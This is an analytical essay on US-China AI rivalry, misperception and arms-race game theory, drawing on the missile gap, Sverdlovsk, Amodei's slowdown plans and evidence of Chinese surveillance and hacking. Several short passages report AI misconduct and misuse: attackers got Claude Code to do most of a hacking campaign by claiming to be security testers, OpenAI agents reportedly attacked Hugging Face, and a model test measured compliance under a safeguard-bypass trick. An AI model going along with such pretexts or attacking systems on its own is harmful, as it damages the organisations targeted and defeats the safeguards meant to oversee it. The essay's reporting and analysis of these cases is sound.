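American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding the expected missile bases. President Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap, but the flights were secret, so he couldn't publish the evidence. The flights had also missed large areas where missiles might be. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights combined. Later missions photographed much of the rest, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and America, reported that the missile programme was in trouble.

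In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though Air Force intelligence argued for a higher figure. The real number was below that range, and the United States was well ahead. The following month the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described America's nuclear superiority, and the missile gap soon faded as a political issue.

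The correction did not end the build-up. The Kennedy administration went on to approve a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force and Congress wanted even more. By then the missiles had supporters who didn't need a gap to justify them. (Better information about a rival can also create dangers of its own.)

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people within weeks. American officials suspected a leak from a military biology site in the city. That would have been evidence of an illegal weapons programme, because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

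The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986. Two years later, Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented their case to American scientists, with details of patients and autopsies. Meselson and many others found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Anthrax does spread through meat, the doctors were knowledgeable, and the Soviet government seemed to be opening up. But the officials had chosen which evidence to show, and the KGB had taken hospital records.

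Independent fieldwork became possible after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in May 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June, and members returned in 1993. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the authorities. The samples showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

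The team also interviewed victims' families to learn where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Tainted meat should have produced cases wherever people bought or ate it, whereas a leak should have produced them downwind. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) includes a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill.

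In this case the alarming belief was right, and a Soviet Union that seemed more open had helped persuade careful scientists of something false. Meselson deserves credit for going back and publishing evidence against an explanation he had found plausible. But it took 13 years from the outbreak, and the collapse of the state that had concealed the leak.

### Evidence that a host cannot arrange

In both cases, the host government could not control the evidence that settled the question. Soviet officials could not hide every missile base from a satellite, and by 1992 they could no longer stop families from saying where their relatives had worked. The investigators also asked questions whose answers would differ depending on which theory was true, such as whether there were launch sites for a large missile force and whether the victims had been downwind of the suspected leak.

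Outsiders can test some beliefs about Chinese AI in similar ways. Analysts can estimate a data centre's size and power supply from satellite images, and anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer's permission. These methods are better than a company tour for checking claims about what China can do, but they reveal much less about what anyone there intends.

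Visitors can make their work more like the later fieldwork in Sverdlovsk by asking questions whose answers others can check. They could ask engineers how long they wait for chips, which chips they use for training and whether colleagues have recently left for government projects, then compare the answers with job advertisements and trade data. Repeating the questions every six months would help even more, because a visitor who knew the situation in spring might notice by autumn if a crash programme had begun to draw chips and scientists away from commercial laboratories.

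## Which fears of Chinese AI are well founded?

The best-supported fears of Chinese AI concern things the Chinese state already does. Its police have used AI against minorities in Xinjiang, its hackers have broken into foreign networks, and its armed forces are buying AI systems. There is weaker evidence for the larger fear that a Chinese lead in AI would let Beijing dominate democracies. People with that fear can accept nearly everything visitors have reported about Chinese companies, because they worry about the government those companies answer to and not about the engineers.

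### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, which lays out a plan for slowing AI down, gives the best-known version of this fear. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each AI company, then companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and finally democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. China becomes a problem at the second step, because if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese ones will eventually pass them. Amodei therefore wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" American companies hold. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this passage critically.

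Amodei gave two reasons why he thought a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". The first is that Chinese developers would run risks of losing control of AI that he thinks American companies are carefully preventing. The second is that, if they avoided an accident, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage in full and calls the argument "more asserted than demonstrated".

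Amodei wanted to keep the lead through the tighter chip controls that annoyed his Chinese critics, action against distillation, and better security at American AI companies. Chips come first because Washington can restrict China's access to them, while China already has talented engineers and cheap electricity. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

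A longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The present American lead is probably three to eight months, so companies that slowed down by a year would lose it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) estimates that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about the delay Amodei wants.

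Anthropic also expects a longer lead to make China easier to negotiate with. When the race is close, fear of falling behind pushes companies to release models with less testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more to bargain with. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) kept both parts of the policy, calling for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

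This argument has a timing problem. Amodei expected his measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years, but in the same essay he worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. A lead that arrived in 2029 would be too late to allow a long slowdown in 2027, although stopping distillation might work faster than restricting chips. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that the decisive period has also moved later. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now puts it in 2028.

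### Would an American lead make the world safer?

If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it may matter little which country builds it first. Lifland (2026) makes this argument for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and he would then go as slowly as possible while trying to hold China back.

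Amodei and Lifland would therefore both restrict China in some circumstances. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If it takes two years, a two-year lead could be long enough. If it takes ten, no lead proposed so far would be, and an agreement with China becomes much more important than staying ahead.

Shultz disputes the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks. Amodei's own essay partly supports Shultz, since it describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. But American companies do seem more careful than Chinese ones about misuse. According to Anthropic's paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. The paper also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests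 when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Such tests measure how easily a person can misuse a model, and are little evidence of whether its developer could lose control of it.

An American monopoly would also be dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Citizens of allied countries lost access too. Another worry is who within America would hold the power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu's fear of Anthropic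 was an extreme form of this worry.

American institutions limit what a president or a company can do with AI. Anthropic could sue the Defense Department, for example, while a Chinese company in a similar dispute with the army would be much less likely to win in court. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it would not reassure Beijing, because American courts and voters are not there to protect China.

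Trying to build a large lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that Amodei's language also undermines his own aims. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study did not test political leaders, who might negotiate anyway.

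### Planning for what China could do

Many people who worry about China would not be reassured by proof that it has no plan to build superintelligence. A government can change its plans in a single meeting, but it takes years to build factories and data centres and to train engineers. On this view, a careful state prepares for what a rival could do. The British diplomat Eyre Crowe made a similar argument in a 1907 memorandum on Germany. He could not tell whether Germany was deliberately seeking to dominate Europe, but he thought Britain did not need to know, because a Germany with the strongest army and navy would be just as dangerous either way.

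China is the obvious country for the United States to plan for. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment called it the only country with the military, economic, diplomatic and technological means to displace the United States as the world's most influential country. China's AI policy may also still be undecided. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* finds that the central government has not settled on one approach to AI and is supporting several, and says there are new reasons to think officials take superintelligence seriously.

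Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse if the government wanted their technology, because a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In its paper, Anthropic asks readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had been first to develop a model like Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The Chinese state would then have had first use of it, whatever the engineers intended.

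The argument is a weaker reason to assume the worst about the near future, because China's capabilities are limited too. If Beijing decided tomorrow to race to superintelligence, it would still be short of chips and money. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Washington would probably have time to notice a change of policy and respond.

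Planning based on capabilities also has no natural limit. A Chinese planner who used Crowe's reasoning would conclude from America's much greater computing power that China was in danger, even if every American official meant well. The argument is strongest for precautions that threaten nobody, such as fixing software flaws and guarding model weights against theft.

### Military use of commercial AI

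The Chinese military is clearly interested in commercial AI, but how much of that AI works in the field is much less clear. Anthropic's paper says that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with hacking. In October 2025, Reuters found independent evidence of this interest in patents, research papers and procurement records. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks by itself, and about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models.

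A tender shows what an army wants to buy and a patent shows what somebody has designed, but neither proves that soldiers have a working system. Some allegations have even less public evidence. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told a House committee that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons "powered by Chinese AI technology". *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), a hawkish opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, repeats the statement without naming the weapons or giving any evidence.

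The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models does not show that the company is working for it, because anyone can download them. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had also built a military tool on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, which said it had not authorised this. In 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but the official's evidence is not public.

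Shultz replies that the United States is the country now relying on AI in war, and that Anthropic's own model has helped it fight Iran. This means that buying commercial AI is normal for a modern army and so is poor evidence of a plan to attack, though it doesn't make Chinese weapons any less dangerous to Taiwan or to American forces.

Bauschard makes a better objection to Amodei's example of AI-driven drones. To field large numbers of drones, a country needs minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines, and a slightly better model provides none of these. China already makes most of the world's small civilian drones. Its factories may therefore be a more immediate military problem for the United States than its language models, and restrictions on data-centre chips would do little to limit what those factories produce.

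### Surveillance and repression

The evidence is strongest on surveillance, and much of it comes from the Chinese authorities' own software and documents. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by the police in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The app sent data to a central system that combined personal records, camera footage and checkpoint data, and flagged people for officers to investigate. The system could flag someone for using too much electricity or often avoiding the front door.

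Later that year the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents about the same system. According to one police bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China denies this and says the camps were vocational centres meant to prevent extremism.

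These systems are older than today's language models, so they show what the state is willing to do with AI but not what the newest AI adds. Repressive governments have needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic forecasts that powerful AI will remove this limit. This is plausible, since a language model can read far more messages than any police force. There are signs that it has begun. Shultz cites recent press reports that China has built AI into local "predictive policing" and is using AI tools to tighten censorship.

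However, repression doesn't require the world's best model. A government can sort its citizens' messages with a year-old model, so a longer American lead would not protect people in Xinjiang. Chip controls might help a little by raising the cost of monitoring over a billion people. A lead would matter more in other countries. Anthropic says Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats there stifle dissent.

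### Hacking with AI

Chinese state hackers were a serious threat before they used AI. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies reported that a group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these networks in a crisis. China denied involvement.

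That same month OpenAI and Microsoft reported that two other Chinese state-linked groups had used ChatGPT, mostly for modest jobs such as translation and correcting code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was helping a security firm to test its defences. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work.

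Anthropic could see the conversations, so its account of what Claude did is strong evidence. The link to the Chinese state is harder to check. Anthropic said it was highly confident of the link but did not publish the technical details outsiders would need to confirm it, and several security researchers complained about this.

The hackers used Claude, an American model, so America's lead in AI did not stop China from carrying out the attack. Better checks on who uses Claude might have prevented it. The spread of strong open-weight models since then has increased the danger, and criminals or other governments can use those models too.

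Chinese officials have reason for a similar fear, because the United States also hacks other countries and is using AI to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

### Stolen secrets and smuggled chips

At least one case of AI-related theft has gone through a full trial. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the data centres that use them while secretly involved with technology companies in China. Under American law, a conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.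 It does not require proof that the government ordered the theft, and the verdict did not establish that Beijing had done so.

Fears of chip smuggling also have some basis. In the largest case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The charges were still unproven when Anthropic described the case in May.

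Other claims go beyond this evidence. The Washington Examiner article says that Chinese developers have closed the gap "at the behest of" the Communist Party, but its examples mostly concern companies and smugglers, who have their own commercial reasons to act. Mahmood also accused Chinese actors of planting false data in the training sets of American models, but the article names no affected model.

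### Distillation

The accusations of distillation are detailed, but the accusers hold most of the evidence. Anthropic said three Chinese companies had put more than 16 million questions to Claude through fake accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic's records are good evidence that somebody sent the questions, but outsiders have not been able to examine the internet addresses and account details it used to trace them to particular companies. A White House memo in the spring described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", and three security agencies repeated the charge in September. These statements are only partial confirmation if the government was relying on the companies' reports. Statements from the Chinese side are more convincing. Anthropic's paper cites a former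 ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own data, and an article in a state-owned publication that described it as a "back door" the laboratories depend on.

China's commerce ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Global Times, but defended distillation as common practice. The ministry seems to mean that Chinese companies do distil other models but break no rules by doing so. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) also describes distillation as fairly common across the industry. The China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accuses Washington of hypocrisy for letting American companies distil Chinese open-weight models. But the two cases differ, because DeepSeek, for instance, published R1 under a licence that allows distillation, while Anthropic forbids it and blocks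 users in China.

China has a better argument about the law. In its paper, Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt. Breaking a company's terms of use is also not the same as stealing a state secret, and Shultz regards the matter as a commercial concern. Distillation becomes a security concern if it passes on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, without the safeguards. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, so the claim that these models could not compete without it is unproven.

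### Which fears company reporting could allay

Reporting on Chinese companies could calm fears about those companies, although on safety work and distillation it has sometimes supported the critics. It can do very little to calm fears about the police, the army or the intelligence services. Outsiders' knowledge of these institutions has come from leaked documents, police software, procurement records, court cases and the logs of hacked or misused systems.

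The argument from capabilities does not depend on doubting the sincerity of friendly Chinese engineers, so their goodwill cannot answer it. Someone who fears what China's leaders might do with a large AI lead in 2030 would be more reassured by evidence that China could not get one, or by an agreement whose terms inspectors could check.

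## Can a mistaken belief in a race start a real one?

A mistaken belief in a race can start a real one if each country speeds up because it thinks the other already has. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this can happen and when better information could prevent it. The United States and China have clearly reacted to each other's restrictions on chips and minerals, but there is much less evidence that either has pushed the other into a race to superintelligence.

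### Threats that provoke and concessions that tempt

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes a spiral model, in which misperception worsens a security dilemma between two states that mainly want to be safe. One state makes threats or builds up its forces, expecting the other to become more cautious, but the other builds up too. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it takes this response as a sign of aggression and builds up further.

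In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand at others' expense. A rival makes concessions, hoping to satisfy it, but the expanding state concludes that the rival is weak and demands more. In both models, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state adopts a dangerous policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. Study notes at adambrown.info on a later article by Jervis link the spiral to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, when aggressors underestimated how willing other countries were to fight.

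The right policy therefore depends on what China's leaders want. If they mainly want growth and security, tighter chip controls could push them into the kind of AI programme that Americans fear. Looser controls would give them chips and teach them that pressure works if they are waiting for a chance to dominate. The evidence so far suggests that Beijing cares most about spreading AI through the economy, but it does not show what the leaders privately want.

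Leaders often choose the wrong model for interpreting a rival, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current affairs. One remedy is to look for costly signals, meaning actions that a state with different intentions would avoid because they would harm it too much. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips are an example, since they would have badly set back a government racing to superintelligence. Another remedy is to argue openly about what a rival's behaviour means, as President Kennedy's advisers did during the Cuban missile crisis.

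Some security dilemmas involve no mistake. Other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish these "tragic" spirals from conflicts driven by misperception. Correcting false beliefs would do little to stop a tragic spiral.

### A game for two countries

A simple game shows how a false belief can become true. Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing to develop AI and showing restraint, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

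| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the chance, in Washington's view, that China will show restraint. Restraint then gives the United States an average payoff of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be more than two-thirds.

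The threshold is above one half because an American government loses more by mistakenly restraining itself than by mistakenly racing. If it races while China restrains itself, it gets 3 instead of 4, but if it restrains itself while China races, it gets 0 instead of 2. The second loss is twice as large, so even a government that thinks China will probably restrain itself may decide to race.

Suppose each government is 80% confident that the other will show restraint, and both plan to do the same. Somebody then persuades Washington that the chance of Chinese restraint is only 50%. The United States now expects an average payoff of 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint, so it races. Beijing sees this and races too, because it can now get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country ends up with 2, when both could have had 4 through mutual restraint. Officials in Washington can then cite China's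 programme as proof that they were right.

Accurate information could prevent this outcome, but only if it moves a government's estimate across the threshold. If a visitor's report raised Washington's estimate from 30% to 60%, that large correction would not change what Washington does, because both figures are on the same side of the threshold.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each country wants to hold back if the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest over superintelligence has a similar structure, which they call a "trust dilemma". They say that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. The country that fell behind might start a war, and the one in front might lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

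If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing gives an average of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Better information about China's intentions would not help, because even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining itself.

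People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually assume this second game, in which winning alone is better than mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that assumption. A government can be wrong about that as well as about its rival.

### How large is the prize?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out which of the two games a race to AGI would be. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one country speeds up, the cautious one still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing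 control of AGI or its misuse to make weapons.

When both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. Speeding up alone therefore raises a country's chance by 0.5 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating a faster one. The gain from speeding up alone is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared harm from a race is 1, both countries will race. If the harm is greater than the gain, restraint makes sense in this model for a country that thinks the chance of its rival also restraining is higher than the gain divided by the harm. That threshold is two-thirds if the harm is 3, and 20% if the harm is 10. Convincing both governments that a race is dangerous could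 therefore encourage restraint as much as convincing them to trust each other.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the size of the prize and the danger, and they list this as a limitation of their model. The limitation is serious for the United States and China. If Washington put the danger at 1 and Beijing put it at 3, the United States would race whatever it believed about China. Beijing would then have to race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. One government's mistake about the prize or the danger can be enough to start a race, even if neither misjudges the other's intentions.

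A belief that AGI is very close can also undo restraint that would otherwise have lasted. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it each round until one of them builds AGI, earning ordinary returns from their existing AI in the meantime. In the example with a shared cost of 1, if careful development earns 0.25 more per round than speeding up alone, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 20%.

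The model leaves out private companies, treats the two countries as identical, and assumes that one of them is certain to build AGI. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate as countries advance and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### When knowing more adds to the danger

Once countries are racing, learning how capable a rival is can make them more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the simple game, by contrast, accurate information appears harmless at worst.

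Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

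A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, the first team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

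| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the first case, more knowledge always increases the danger. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's have no reason to think cutting corners will help, so they take full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster.

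The result does not always hold. In the second case, which has less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities, the teams are safer when they know about each other than when each knows only about itself.

The same formula shows that exaggerated fear of a rival could make disaster more likely. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.8 but thinks its lead is only 0.2. It will choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80% when it could have been 20%. Overconfidence can be worse. If the lead is 0.2 and the leader thinks it is 0.8, a rival that takes no precautions will overtake it, and disaster is certain.

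Enmity has a counterpart in real politics. *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. During the Cold War, some Americans expressed a similar preference with the slogan "Better dead than Red". In the model, a team that truly preferred disaster to a rival's victory would have an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues did not examine.

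Every team in this model has to race. The model therefore shows the danger of learning that a rival is close behind, but not the effect of learning that a rival isn't racing. Reporting on Chinese companies can provide both kinds of information. Reports that they are only a few months behind might encourage American companies to take risks, while evidence that Beijing has no crash programme might make them more cautious.

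### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a number called decisiveness, m, which sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where e is about 2.718. A country with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

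More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In one example with high enmity, making both sides' capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because a country that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

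Someone who expects a months-long lead to settle the contest assumes that m is high, while someone who expects rivals to catch up soon assumes that it is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the danger. They also suggest that a country might cut corners because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive, even if it does not think so itself. Chinese officials who doubted the American theory of an intelligence explosion might therefore still respond to Americans who believed it.

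Two other results are discouraging. If both the winner's and the loser's technology can cause a disaster, each side takes fewer precautions. And a country that cares a lot about avoiding disaster becomes less careful when its rival cares less. Americans who think Chinese companies neglect safety could therefore reasonably lower their own standards in a race, even though this would make everyone less safe.

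In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when the country that is behind will use a technology before it has learned how to make it safe. In their model, that country waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. According to Hatz, the model also shows that spending on safety can backfire by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner.

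Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with past races. In their account of the missile gap, Soviet secrecy led American officials to think they were far behind and hurry to build missiles. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed that the two countries were close in space technology, and President Eisenhower sped up a delayed satellite project. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far its program had advanced. These cases fit the model but cannot test it, because the researchers chose them.

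The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for a race that began with a mistake. Scientists in the United States and Britain feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable because Germany had a nuclear programme, but that programme never came close to producing a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

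The American project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but they remained uneasy until the first test was over. Soviet spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. The American race against Germany, which was not close to a bomb, had helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

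### Chip controls and Chinese chips

American chip controls are the best place to look for a spiral between the United States and China. Washington restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and China has since worked extremely hard to make its own chips, but it had wanted its own chip industry long before then. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025.

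The controls seem to have strengthened this effort. The chip fund's second round came in October 2019, five months after Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. The timing suggests a link, but a government that already wanted self-sufficiency might have kept raising money anyway.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. They preferred Nvidia's chips, and still do for training, so they had little reason to buy Huawei's until they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang had a motive to exaggerate, because he wanted Washington to relax the controls, but sellers seldom exaggerate their losses to a competitor without some basis. The controls brought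 customers to a chip industry that China already wanted to build.

When Washington allowed more chip sales in 2025, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This response fit neither model. Under the spiral model, relaxing a rule should calm the other side, and under the deterrence model, it should prompt a demand for more chips. Beijing had apparently concluded that Washington could cut off supplies again, and a later concession could not remove that fear.

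The controls did not necessarily fail. China still makes far less computing power than it wants, so the controls may have slowed its AI companies while speeding up its chip industry. A supporter of the controls could accept this whole causal account and still think the trade-off worthwhile.

### Retaliation

Some Chinese responses followed American measures so quickly that coincidence is unlikely. On 2 December 2024 Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips and added about 140 Chinese entities to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

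A larger exchange followed in 2025. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths, and its officials listed the American rule among their grievances. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. At the end of the month the two presidents met in South Korea, and both governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year.

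For ten days this looked like a textbook spiral, but its ending also fits the deterrence model. China threatened measures that would have hurt American manufacturers, and Washington suspended its rule. Beijing suspended its measures too, so each side could conclude that pressure had worked. If both did, the next dispute could be worse.

China proposed export controls on AI on 16 October 2026, but their cause is less clear. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

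America's example may have shaped the draft, but China had its own reasons to write it. The draft resembles Washington's controls and came five weeks after China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the American distillation accusations. But it would be a weak way to punish Americans, because foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that companies have already published is exempt. The ministry also said one aim was to prevent misuse. Beijing had already begun to keep AI technology at home in the spring, when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.

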